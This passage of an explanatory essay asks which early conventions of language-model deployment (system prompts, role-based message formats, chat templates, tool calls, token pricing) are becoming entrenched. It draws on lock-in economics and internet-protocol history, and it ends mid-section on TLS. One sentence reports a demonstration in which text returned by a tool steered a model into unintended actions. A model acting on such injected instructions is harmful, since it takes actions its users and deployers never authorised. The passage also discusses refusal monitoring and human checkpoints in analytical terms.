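# Which early conventions of language model deployment are becoming entrenched

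## What a deployment convention is and how to tell whether it is entrenched

A deployment convention is a shared, mostly unwritten choice about how to give people access to a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and produces a continuation. Companies had to decide where users type, how the model is instructed, what it costs, and perhaps how it connects to other software. Very little of this follows from how the model works, but most companies now make similar choices. People use the model through a chat window. A business that builds a product on the model writes standing instructions that come before the user's first message. Programs send requests in much the same format whichever company's model they call, and companies charge by the amount of text.

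Companies made most of these choices quickly, between 2020 and 2024. Several have since become de facto standards, meaning formats that most of an industry follows although no standards body adopted them. Much software now relies on them, as does some of the training of newer models. How hard it would be to change a given convention now is a separate question from whether changing it would make anyone safer. Both answers depend on technical details, most of which can be seen in a single request.

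### One request, from question to bill

*Tool use*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, gives the example of a weather assistant asked for the current temperature in Paris. In a finished product, the user would type the question into a chat window, the only convention most users ever see. The developer's program then sends the question to the model through an API (application programming interface), the channel programs use to send requests to a model and receive its answers.

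The program sends a list of messages, each labelled with its role, and this list is the request format. The "system" message holds the system prompt, the standing instructions that the deploying company places before anything the user writes. Here it describes a bot that answers weather queries in the unit people use in the place concerned. The "user" message holds the question.

The model receives a list of tools along with the messages. A tool is a function in outside software that the model can request, and the weather assistant has two, one for temperature and one for wind speed. The list contains each function's name, a description of its purpose and the arguments it takes, but not its code. A developer can write these functions or connect to ready-made ones through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for linking AI applications to outside tools and data.

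A model continues a single sequence of tokens, so it cannot take in a list of messages directly. Tokens are units of text, often parts of words, and a thousand of them make about 750 words, according to *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT and Whisper Speech-to-Text APIs*. The software therefore applies a chat template, which turns the list into one sequence and adds reserved tokens to mark where each message begins and ends. The last marker usually opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*. The choice of markers is arbitrary, but each model learns a particular set in training. Two chat models built on the same base, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and according to Hugging Face, either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

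For the Paris question, the model's output is a tool call, a structured message that names the temperature function and supplies "Paris, France" and "celsius" as arguments. A marker ends the turn. The model cannot run the function, so the developer's program runs it, gets the number 22, adds the call and the result to the list of messages, and sends the list back. The model then produces a sentence for the user that gives the temperature as 22°C.

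Commercial APIs attach a stop code to each reply so that the program can tell a tool call from an answer. *Stop reasons and fallback*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists the seven values this code can take in a successful reply from its API. One value marks a normal ending, another marks a reply cut off at the length limit, and a third marks a tool call. The program keeps running tools and sending back results as long as replies carry the tool-call value. A fourth value marks a refusal, meaning that the model declined to respond. Refusals arrive with HTTP status 200, the code web servers use to report success.

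Anthropic describes its API as stateless, meaning it keeps no conversation between requests, so the program must send the whole history every time. Everything in that history counts toward the tokens billed, including the tool descriptions, calls and results. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* says that the API also adds its own system prompt whenever a request includes tools. On Claude Opus 5.5, this prompt is 286 tokens long by default.

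Some invented but plausible numbers show how this adds up. Suppose the first Paris request comes to 400 tokens, the tool call to 40, the result to 10 and the final answer to 15. The second request then carries 450 tokens, which makes 850 tokens of input and 55 of output in all. For its gpt-6.1-sol model, OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, so the exchange would cost a little under a quarter of a cent. Of the 850 input tokens, 400 are the same text charged a second time. (OpenAI does offer a discount: input that it has cached costs a twentieth as much.)

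### When the conventions appeared

- 11 June 2020: OpenAI (2020) opens an API to its GPT-3 models in a private beta. It takes plain text and returns plain text, with no roles.
- 1 October 2020: OpenAI starts charging by the token. Synced (2020) reported a free allowance of 100,000 tokens and a plan of two million for $100 a month. OpenAI confirmed the date and the four price tiers in a statement to Tech Monitor (2020).
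- 30 November 2022: ChatGPT puts a model into a chat window. OpenAI (2022) trained it on dialogues and tried to make it refuse inappropriate requests, with a separate filter to warn about or block some unsafe content.
- 1 March 2023: OpenAI sells the model behind ChatGPT through an API that takes a list of messages with roles. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* mentions, "for the curious", the chat template underneath, which the company named ChatML.
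- Mid-March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, and AIwire (2023) reports that developers can set its style and task through a system message, in place of ChatGPT's fixed personality.
- 13 June 2023: OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduces tool calls, under the name of function calling, with two models fine-tuned (given further training) to produce them.
- 25 November 2024: Anthropic publishes MCP, with Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presenting it as a replacement for separate connectors to every data source.

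OpenAI introduced everything on this list except MCP, much of it provisionally and apparently without intending to set industry standards. Its first API was a beta for selected users, and when OpenAI published its first price list, it promised to keep evaluating prices during that beta. ChatGPT was a free "research preview", and OpenAI said it wanted to learn the system's strengths and weaknesses from users.

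### Popular or entrenched?

A convention is entrenched if its users would keep it even after something better came along, because each of them would lose more by switching than they would gain. Economists call this lock-in. Widely used things are often entrenched, but some, such as individual models, are easy to replace. When OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo at a tenth of the price of its older models, it reported that early testers had switched with only small adjustments to their prompts. OpenAI was selling the model, but its report is plausible.

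Market share alone is therefore weak evidence that a convention is entrenched. Five tests together give better evidence. One measures popularity, and the other four assess how hard the convention would be to abandon and who could organize the change.

One test of whether a convention is entrenched is how many competitors follow it. The count needs some care, because competitors can share a convention but implement it differently. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), an experimental paper on how role labels affect whether models flag errors, recorded the tokens that mark each role in every model it tested. It reports that different model families mark the same system, user and tool roles with entirely different token sequences, so the shared convention is the roles and not their markers. Even the use of roles varies somewhat. Hugging Face's software returns a tool's result in a message with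 the role "tool", while Anthropic's API expects it inside a message from the user.

One test of whether a convention is entrenched is what people have built on it. Much of that is ordinary software, where an adapter, a program that translates between two standards, can often handle a change. Training a model on a convention is harder to undo. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI converted the training data of an earlier model into dialogue. Anthropic's *How tool use works* calls the formats for a few common tools, such as running shell commands and editing files, "trained-in" because the company optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact formats. Claude calls these tools more reliably than a developer's own equivalents. OpenAI warns that its open-weight gpt-oss models "will not work correctly" without the company's own chat format. An adapter can hide such a format from the developer,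 but the model still depends on it.

Competition between formats does not necessarily weaken this entrenchment. OpenAI's Open Responses specification is meant to let developers switch between models without rewriting their code. In InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows*, the developer Sam Witteveen predicts that the makers of open models such as Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek will train for both that specification and Anthropic's API, which would put two rival conventions in the same weights.

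Another test is how difficult past attempts to change the convention were. This evidence is the most direct of the five kinds and the scarcest. OpenAI had planned to retire three early versions of its chat models on 13 September 2023, but in July, after feedback from customers, it postponed the retirement until at least 13 June 2024. Replacing one model version with another leaves the request format unchanged, so a change of format would probably meet more resistance, though the delayed retirement doesn't show how much more. If nobody has tried to change a convention, this test can't show whether it is entrenched.

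How entrenched a convention is depends partly on whether anyone has the authority to change it. OpenAI can change its own API at any time, though users may complain, but it cannot change the copies that other companies have made. MCP started with a written specification and a company behind it, so anyone who wanted a change had someone to ask. Nobody owns the idea that a conversation is a list of messages with roles. A convention without an owner can be harder to change than one whose owner resists change, because everyone who follows it has to switch separately.

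Finally, a convention is more entrenched if laws or contracts name it, because they give people a reason to keep it that has nothing to do with engineering. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, searched for policy documents that deal explicitly with system-level instructions, the broader category that includes system prompts, and found eight. A US executive order of July 2025 on federal purchases of language models allows vendors to show compliance with its neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, among other documents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from the same month, includes the system prompt in a specification that evaluators of the most advanced models should receive. These legal ties are weak, since the American provision is optional and the European code is voluntary, but both documents would need rewriting if system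 prompts disappeared.

The tests can give conflicting results, which a single combined score would hide. Chat templates look weakly entrenched by the number of competitors, since each model family has its own, but each template is about as deeply built into its model as a convention can be.

### When a convention matters for safety

Some conventions could last for decades without harming anyone. For example, OpenAI's API writes the content of a tool call as a string of text, while Hugging Face's library takes a structured dictionary. Mixing them up can cause errors or what Hugging Face calls "strange model behavior", but that is probably only a nuisance for programmers.

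A convention matters for safety if it affects whether people can instruct a deployed model, monitor it, stop it, or hold someone to account for what it does. This definition covers only the arrangements around the model, so it excludes much that people might reasonably call safety, such as what the model learned in training.

Each of these comes up in the Paris exchange. The system prompt is the deploying company's main way to instruct the model in a particular product, but its effect is uncertain. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers, found contradictory claims about how reliably models follow such instructions, and warned regulators of a "false sense of control". The stop code matters for monitoring because Anthropic's refusals arrive as successful responses, so a program that watches only for failed requests will miss every refusal.

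Stopping a model can mean cutting off a customer or blocking a single action. When OpenAI launched its API in 2020, it gave the ability to cut off customers as one reason for not releasing the model itself, since nobody can adjust access to a published model that turns out to have harmful uses. Tool calls make it possible to block a single action, because a person or a program can step in after the model requests a function and before the software runs it. In June 2023, OpenAI advised developers to ask for the user's confirmation before sending an email or making a purchase. In the same announcement, it acknowledged a demonstration in which text returned by a tool had steered a model into unintended actions. However, the tool-call format doesn't require any check. In the basic loop that Anthropic describes, the program runs each tool as soon as the stop code indicates a tool call, and developers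 have to add any check themselves.

Accountability gets difficult because several parties write instructions for the same model. The company that trained it sets some, the developer of the product adds others, and a customer may add more. Neumann and colleagues point out that these parties often can't see everything the others have written. With every request, a developer who ran the weather assistant on Claude would pay for 286 tokens of instructions written by Anthropic.

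## How technical standards lock in, and how strong the evidence is

Economists have studied lock-in closely since the early 1980s. They largely agree on how it can happen but disagree about how often it has left people with a worse technology than they could have had. Much of that dispute is about the typewriter keyboard.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

The best-known model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), though economists usually cite the version he published in 1989. In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Customers arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old machines wear out. Each has to choose at once and keeps the choice for good. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but all of them get more from a technology the more people have already adopted it.

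Suppose each customer's favourite is worth 20 to them by itself and the rival is worth 10, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1. If nA people have already chosen A and nB have chosen B, the next customer faces these values:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who prefers A | 20 + 0.1 × nA | 10 + 0.1 × nB |
| Customer who prefers B | 10 + 0.1 × nA | 20 + 0.1 × nB |

Early customers follow their own taste, because the numbers of adopters are too small to change their choice. But a customer who prefers B will take A once 10 + 0.1 × nA is greater than 20 + 0.1 × nB, which happens when A leads by more than 100 adopters. In general, the threshold is the gap in taste divided by the benefit per earlier adopter, here 10 / 0.1. Once A's lead passes that threshold, every later customer chooses A and adds to the lead. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than 100 ahead.

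Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, as in a running tally of coin tosses. The lead is certain to cross one threshold or the other eventually, and from then on all new customers choose the same technology. Someone who knew every customer's tastes and payoffs, but not the order in which customers arrived, couldn't predict which technology they would choose.

Lock-in can take a long time. In a series of coin tosses, the gap between heads and tails takes about 10,000 tosses, on average, to reach 100. If each earlier adopter added 1 instead of 0.1, the threshold would be 10 instead of 100, and the market would lock after little more than 100 customers on average. Strong network effects therefore greatly shorten the period in which the outcome is still open.

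After the market locks in, small incentives stop working. When A leads by 110, a subsidy for B of slightly more than 1 would win back customers who prefer B. When A leads by 300, the subsidy would have to exceed 20, and one above 40 would also win over customers who prefer A, driving A out. Arthur warned that a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance would be on a "razor-edge".

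Lock-in is not necessarily harmful. Tastes in the example are evenly split, so a market with only A is about as good as a market with only B. Lock-in can do harm if the technologies improve at different rates. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to its first adopter and B only 4, but B improves faster and would be the better choice for any group of more than thirty. The first customer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next customer, and nobody adopts B.

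Lock-in can also happen without chance. Arthur thought it most often happens when people adopt a technology for good reasons and conditions change after they and their equipment have adapted to it. He gave the example of FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s. AI conventions may fit this pattern better than the coin-toss account, since companies chose many of them for models that could do much less than today's.

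The model is deliberately simple. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut the price of either to win customers. Customers can't wait, and they care only about people who adopted before them. Arthur acknowledged that with a pure standard, such as a keyboard layout, people also care about who will join later. Expectations can then decide the outcome, because people join the standard they expect to win, which helps it win.

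### Paul David and the keyboard

The economic historian Paul David gave the theory its most famous example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He asked why computer keyboards still had the QWERTY layout when nothing about a computer required it. Christopher Sholes, who invented the typewriter that introduced the layout, had rearranged an alphabetical keyboard to stop the typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, from jamming. Other designs soon avoided the jamming, and some had a layout whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. The United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

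David explained this by three conditions. One is technical interrelatedness, meaning that the parts of a system are worth more if they match. This became important when touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, because typists began to memorize a particular layout. A typewriter was worth more to an employer if typists knew its keyboard, and a typist's training was worth more if many employers had machines with that layout.

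Another condition is economies of scale across the whole system. Every office that bought a QWERTY machine gave trainees more reason to learn QWERTY, so the layout became cheaper to use as it spread. David's remaining condition is that some investments are nearly irreversible. Typists couldn't easily unlearn a layout, while manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Much like those typists, a language model trained on one chat format can't easily switch to another.

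David also made a stronger claim, that the industry had standardized on the wrong system. His evidence was a rival layout that August Dvorak and a colleague had patented in 1932. According to US Navy experiments in the 1940s, retraining typists on Dvorak's layout would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. But David warned that a single story couldn't establish how much of the world works this way.

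### The case against the keyboard story

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. They retold their case for general readers in *Typing Errors*, published in Reason in 1996. Several scholars had cited a Navy study that Liebowitz and Margolis couldn't find in any library. They eventually got a copy from Dvorak International.

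In the study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards for 83 hours, and their average speed rose 75 percent, from 32 to 56 words a minute. A second group of 18 typists had further training on QWERTY and gained only 28 percent, from 29 words a minute. However, the study measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but it compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four, so the QWERTY group's early progress counted as part of its starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half, which suggests a true gain of around 50 percent.

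Other problems are harder to quantify. The Dvorak group had newly overhauled typewriters, but it is unclear from the report whether the other group did, or how the typists were chosen. According to Earle Strong, a professor who later ran his own test, Dvorak himself conducted the Navy experiment. Dvorak owned the patent and had received at least $130,000 for his keyboard research.

Strong ran his test for the General Services Administration, the agency that buys equipment for the US government. The Independent Institute dates it to 1956. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. His groups were small, but they were comparable, unlike those in the Navy study.

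Another weakness of the popular story is that QWERTY clearly had serious competitors. In that story, QWERTY succeeded because of an 1888 contest in which supposedly the only touch typist in the world happened to use a QWERTY machine. But Reason cites newspaper reports of many such contests. In one 1889 demonstration, a man using a rival layout typed 142 words a minute for five minutes.

This leaves open whether Dvorak is slightly better. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, noted that three studies that Liebowitz and Margolis themselves cited found Dvorak faster by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent. He argued that advantages like these should win in a competitive market unless something blocks them, and that David's three conditions would explain the block.

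Whether lock-in explains the persistence of QWERTY may depend on who is choosing the keyboard. If a trained typist spends 100 hours retraining to become 5 percent faster, it takes about 2,000 hours of typing, or a year of full-time work, to recover that time, so staying with QWERTY is reasonable. A beginner has nothing to unlearn and could gain the 5 percent without retraining, so lock-in is a better explanation for beginners than for trained typists. Even so, a loss of a few percent is small for the most famous example of market failure.

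Kay has since come to doubt the example as well. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) counted how often neighbouring typebars would strike in succession when typing a Mark Twain book of about 145,000 words. They found 146 cases with QWERTY and 2,358 with Dvorak, so QWERTY was close to the best available solution for the machines of its day. This weakens the idea that people got stuck with a poor layout by accident, though it doesn't show that QWERTY is the best layout for a computer.

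### Which kinds of lock-in are mistakes

Part of the dispute comes from the term path dependence, which covers any outcome that depends on the order of earlier events. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis divided it into three degrees. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left one day and does so for life. In second-degree path dependence, people come to regret the choice, but nobody could have known better when they made it. In third-degree path dependence, the only kind that shows a market has failed, people made a remediable error by passing up an option they knew was better and worth the full cost of switching.

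Liebowitz and Margolis expected such errors to be rare, and they explained why using Arthur's example. In it, technology B is worth less at first but is better for any group of more than thirty. If customers know this and expect a large group, they can choose B from the start. If nobody knows it, nobody could have remedied the mistake. If only a few people know it, they can profit by acquiring the rights to B, paying early customers to adopt it and recovering the cost from later ones.

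Home video recorders seem to support this. Sony began selling its Betamax machines in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. Its first tapes lasted one hour. When the rival VHS format arrived in the summer of 1977, its machines could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax could by then. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by more than two to one by mid-1979. Betamax, not VHS, had the early lead, and most technical reviews found its picture no better. Arthur had nevertheless used VHS as an example of an early lead that grew, and thought it might have been the inferior format.

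However, Liebowitz and Margolis define a remediable error very demandingly. They count staying put as efficient if the effort and expense of organizing a joint move would outweigh its benefits. That is sensible when deciding whether a government should intervene, but the users are just as locked in. David replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that the policy implications of path dependence are "more subtle" than critics presumed.

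Their way out of lock-in also requires someone who can own the better standard and collect enough of the gains. The companies behind VHS could do that. It would be harder with a convention that nobody owns and whose main drawback is a safety risk to people who aren't customers, because they wouldn't be paying for the improvement.

### Markets in the laboratory

People can always argue about which standard was better in a historical case, but in an experiment the researcher decides. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, had people choose repeatedly between two platforms, one of which paid better if everyone used it. According to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university at the time, 80 participants played in groups of four, with two people of each type, like buyers and sellers. Participants earned more on a platform if the other type was there and less if a rival of their own type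 was. Many groups had access only to the inferior platform for the first five of fifteen rounds.

All 60 of these markets moved to the better platform. A later experiment, *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011), again found that markets tipped to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality, even where theory allowed both to survive.

The economics blogger Bozzo (2009) objected that Hossain and Morgan's markets didn't really have increasing returns in David's sense. The payoffs partly support this objection. In one version, each person earned 7 after fees if all four used the worse platform and 9 if all four used the better one. Someone who moved alone earned only 1. But if one buyer and one seller moved together, each still earned 7, so two people could start the move without losing money. Participants also had nothing to unlearn. An industry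 with thousands of companies and years of accumulated software is much harder to move.

The result was also fragile. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with students in Norway and got much the same outcome. In other sessions, they raised only the payoff for a participant who is on the inferior platform with both members of the other type and no rival, from 13 to 24 before fees in the set of payoffs described above. According to standard theory, this shouldn't matter, because such an arrangement can't last. Yet the better platform's share was below 30 percent in the last ten rounds, whereas with the original payoffs it had stayed above 80 percent after the first few free rounds.

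Even with the raised payoffs, the groups never became locked in to the inferior platform. In the final set of rounds, 27 percent of participants changed platform from one round to the next, compared with 4 percent under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland did find that participants were about 10 percentage points less likely to choose the better platform when the inferior one had come first. Together, the experiments suggest that small groups can escape a bad start when the better option is visible and switching is easy, though not under all payoffs.

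### When everyone waits for someone else

Companies can also stay with an old standard even though they would all be better off if they switched together. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner called this excess inertia in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). They showed that it can happen when each company is unsure what the others want, but not when the companies have the same preferences and know it.

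For example, suppose two companies each earn 10 with the old standard and would each earn 13 if both moved to a new one. A company that moves alone earns 4. Each would follow if the other moved first, but thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that the other would do the same. The expected earnings from moving first are 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 4, or 9.4, which is less than 10. Both companies therefore stay, and each earns 3 less than if both had moved, because neither knows what the other would do. If each put the chance at 70 percent, the expected earnings would be 10.3, and it would make sense to move first.

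Talking can solve this problem when the companies agree, but Farrell and Saloner found that it can make inertia worse when their interests differ. In later work they described the opposite error, in which newcomers rush to a new standard and strand the people who still depend on the old one.

Railways have faced lock-in with track gauge, the distance between the rails. A train built for one gauge normally can't run on another. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.Net, explains that a gauge is more valuable to a railway the more connecting railways use it. More than half the world's track now has a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with that gauge on coal tramways and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, begun in the late 1820s. Spain, Russia and India have kept wider gauges. A railway mostly needs to match its neighbours,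 so different regions can settle on different standards and keep them.

Most railways in the southern United States had used a gauge of five feet for decades, while most northern lines used Stephenson's. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, after months of preparation, the southern companies moved one rail inward by three inches on more than 11,000 miles of track. The new gauge, 4 feet 9 inches, was close enough to Stephenson's for northern cars to run on it.

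Conditions were unusually good because there were few enough companies to agree on a date, and all of them stood to gain from through traffic. The gauge they moved to was more common, not technically better. The episode is therefore strong evidence that people value compatibility and can organize an expensive change to get it. It is little evidence about whether an industry can leave a standard that everyone already shares.

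The evidence that standards persist is good. Proof that an inferior standard persisted and caused large, avoidable losses is much rarer, because it requires reliable measures of what people would have gained by switching and what switching would have cost. The keyboard studies suggest a gain of a few percent at most, and the video recorder market did switch. Liebowitz and Margolis wrote in the 1990s that nobody had convincingly documented a remediable market error. But economists have studied only a few cases this closely, and keyboards may be a poor guide to software. Internet protocols, to which engineers added security late, are a closer parallel to AI conventions.

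### What adapters change

In Arthur's model, an adapter between A and B would give each technology's customers some of the benefit of the other's adopters. If it passed on 90 percent of that benefit, A's lead would count for only a tenth as much, so the lead needed for lock-in would rise from 100 customers to 1,000. Because the average wait grows with the square of that lead, the market would stay open for about a million customers instead of 10,000, and with a perfect adapter it would never lock in.

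An adapter can even reopen a locked market. When A leads by 300 adopters, that lead is worth 30 to a new customer, which outweighs a preference for B worth 10. The 90 percent adapter cuts the lead's value to 3, so new customers who prefer B choose it again. Building an adapter is often easier than persuading everyone to switch on the same day.

Adapters have drawbacks. Railways with different gauges had to move cars from one set of wheels to another or lay a third rail, and they paid for this as long as the difference lasted. In a 1992 article, Farrell and Saloner pointed out that imperfect adapters can leave people worse off overall, because users who would otherwise have agreed on one standard may keep two and lose something in every translation. In software, translation often loses information that only one side can represent. If one company's API reports why a model refused and another's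 has no field for the reason, a program that translates between them may drop it.

An adapter also can't convert some investments, such as a typist's training. Computers made it almost free to switch a keyboard to another layout, and in 1985 David pointed to an Apple computer with a built-in switch for Dvorak. Few people have adopted Dvorak since, because typists still have to learn the new layout.

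## How security was added late to internet standards

Thousands of companies write software that uses the same internet protocols, and much of that software runs for years without updates. Engineers have still had to change the protocols, sometimes to add capacity and sometimes to add a protection that the first version lacked. One such change took fourteen months, while another has been under way since the 1990s and is about half done.

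### The ARPANET's deadline

The ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew, began in 1969. Its computers exchanged data through a protocol called NCP, which didn't work for the radio and satellite networks that the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, was also funding. In 1973, researchers started work on a replacement, TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that still carries internet traffic.

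Postel's *NCP/TCP transition plan* (1981) gave every organization with a computer on the network until 1 January 1982 to start converting that computer to TCP. ARPA would remove NCP a year later. In the meantime, a few relay computers would run both protocols. Someone on an NCP machine would log in to a relay, and from there to a TCP-only machine.

Postel worried about overloading the relays. As a rough measure of their load, he multiplied the number of NCP-only computers by the number of TCP-only ones. He expected the network to grow from 200 computers to 250 during 1982, and the load to peak at 3,825 in September, with 85 NCP-only and 45 TCP-only machines. If the first 200 computers had been split evenly between NCP-only and TCP-only, the load would have been 10,000. In his projection, which he called "rather speculative", the load stayed manageable because most computers would run both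 protocols for a while and so wouldn't need a relay.

In March 1982, the Defense Department made TCP/IP its official standard, according to the Internet Society (2016). Some sites put off switching from NCP until the last moment and asked for more time, but ARPA cut NCP off anyway. Running both protocols did no lasting harm because the arrangement had an end date that ARPA could enforce.

The plan introduced SMTP, the protocol that mail servers still use to pass messages to each other. Postel also warned programmers against shortcuts that others had already taken, such as ignoring the optional fields in the new protocols. Engineers often need such fields to add something to a protocol.

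### IPv6 and the cost of running both

Version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) allows about 4.3 billion addresses. By 1990, engineers could see this wouldn't be enough. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published the first complete specification of a successor, IPv6, in December 1998. Its addresses are four times as long, so the supply is practically inexhaustible. But according to *The IPv6 transition* (2024), by APNIC, the registry that hands out addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, IPv6 was no faster, more versatile or more secure than IPv4.

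A computer with only IPv4 can't communicate directly with one that has only IPv6. The IETF expected everyone to run both versions for a while and then drop the old one, much as the ARPANET had done, but this time nobody set a date for dropping it. A network that added IPv6 still needed IPv4 to reach everyone who hadn't, so it paid for two systems and couldn't retire either. Application developers had little reason to support IPv6 before operating systems did, and internet providers had little reason to offer it before applications supported it. This is the excess inertia that Farrell and Saloner described.

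Operating system makers adopted IPv6 first, which made things worse for a time. Their IPv6 computers were isolated on an IPv4 network, so software wrapped IPv6 traffic inside IPv4 to get it across. One automatic method failed in 20 to 30 percent of connections and another in about 40 percent, and people partly blamed IPv6 itself.

Meanwhile, operators stretched the supply of IPv4 addresses with network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one public address while a router tracks which traffic belongs to which device. An operator can install NAT without waiting for anyone else. APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026) estimates that 30 billion devices now share about 3 billion addresses. Adapters can keep a market open, but NAT mostly removed the reason to leave IPv4. Applications that couldn't work behind NAT also fell out of use, though few people noticed.

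IPv6 spread fastest where the company installing it benefited. Fourth-generation mobile networks could carry both versions at no extra cost, and newcomers with no older IPv4 network to protect, such as Reliance Jio in India, found IPv6 cheaper. IPv6's share rose from 0.5 percent in 2012 to 17.4 percent at the start of 2018.

On 28 March 2026, 50.10 percent of Google's users reached it over IPv6, the first time the share had passed half, Ford reported in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (2026). The share was 73 percent in France and 10 percent in Spain. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a lower worldwide figure, 42 percent, mainly because APNIC weights each country by its number of internet users. Measures of traffic can be much lower. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026), the engineer Randy Bush attributed Google's figure to "us humans looking at youtube"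 and noted that IPv6 was about 10 percent of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle. The exchange figure probably understates IPv6 use, since video often comes from servers inside a provider's own network and never crosses an exchange.

In 2024, APNIC extended the recent trend in IPv6 adoption in a straight line, which put the end of the transition in late 2045. Even new companies have been slow to adopt IPv6. OpenAI opened its API in 2020 but began accepting IPv6 connections only on 1 September 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

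### Email without proof of the sender

SMTP has no built-in defence against a forged sender, as *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) notes. An email carries two sender addresses, one that mail servers use for delivery and one in the "From" line that the reader sees. SMTP lets the sender write anything in either.

*Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023) describes three protections that engineers have added to email. One of them, the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), was first published as an experiment in 2006. It lets the owner of a domain list the computers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks this list for the domain in the sender address used for delivery, which can differ from the address in the "From" line. A fraudster who owns fraud.example can therefore pass the check with a fraud.example delivery address and still write bank.example in the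 "From" line.

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a domain's cryptographic signature to a message, but the fraudster can sign as fraud.example. DMARC, from 2015, closes this gap by requiring the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the "From" line. It also lets the bank ask receiving servers to reject messages that fail, treat them as spam, or deliver and report them.

Few domains used DMARC, the last and most important part. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) checked the million most popular domains in 2017. Among those set up to receive mail, 53.8 percent had SPF and 5.4 percent had DMARC. Email administrators in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) saw the value of the protections but also their flaws. When someone forwards a message, it arrives from a computer that isn't on the original sender's SPF list. When a mailing list adds a footer,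 the DKIM signature no longer matches. A company that adopted strict rules therefore risked losing its own legitimate mail, while much of the benefit went to people who would otherwise have received forgeries.

Google gave senders a stronger reason to authenticate their mail by refusing messages that weren't authenticated. In 2022, it began to require some form of authentication for messages to Gmail, and the number of unauthenticated messages that users received fell by 75 percent, according to Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. In October 2023, it announced stricter rules that would require anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC from February 2024. Yahoo introduced similar requirements.

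Google enforced the rules in stages. At first, it returned temporary errors for a small portion of the messages that broke them, and from April 2024 it gradually began rejecting such mail, as TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam* reported. Each error included a code for the problem, such as 4.7.27 for a message that failed SPF, so senders could find the fault before they lost much mail. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that enforcement became stricter again in November 2025.

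Google reported that Gmail users received 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion, and that 50 percent more bulk senders were following its recommended practices. If the first two figures share a baseline, the total fell from about 408 billion to about 143 billion. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* is the source for Google's figures, and both Google and Valimail, which sells email authentication, have an interest in the rules appearing to work. But Valimail also saw 2.5 million domains publish new authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024, and a change that sudden is hard to explain without the deadline.

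These figures measure authentication, not honesty. A fraudster can still authenticate mail from a domain that looks like a bank's. The rules also don't cover lower-volume senders. In a scan of 12 million domains, *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF on 56.5 percent.

*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that the IETF moved DMARC onto its Standards Track on 20 May 2026. By then, Google had required DMARC for bulk email to Gmail users for more than two years.

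### Why TLS 1.3 pretends to be TLS 1.2

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. In older versions, the browser first sent the number of the newest version it supported, and the server replied with the newest version they both supported. An old server that received a higher number than it recognized was supposed to reply with its own, lower one.

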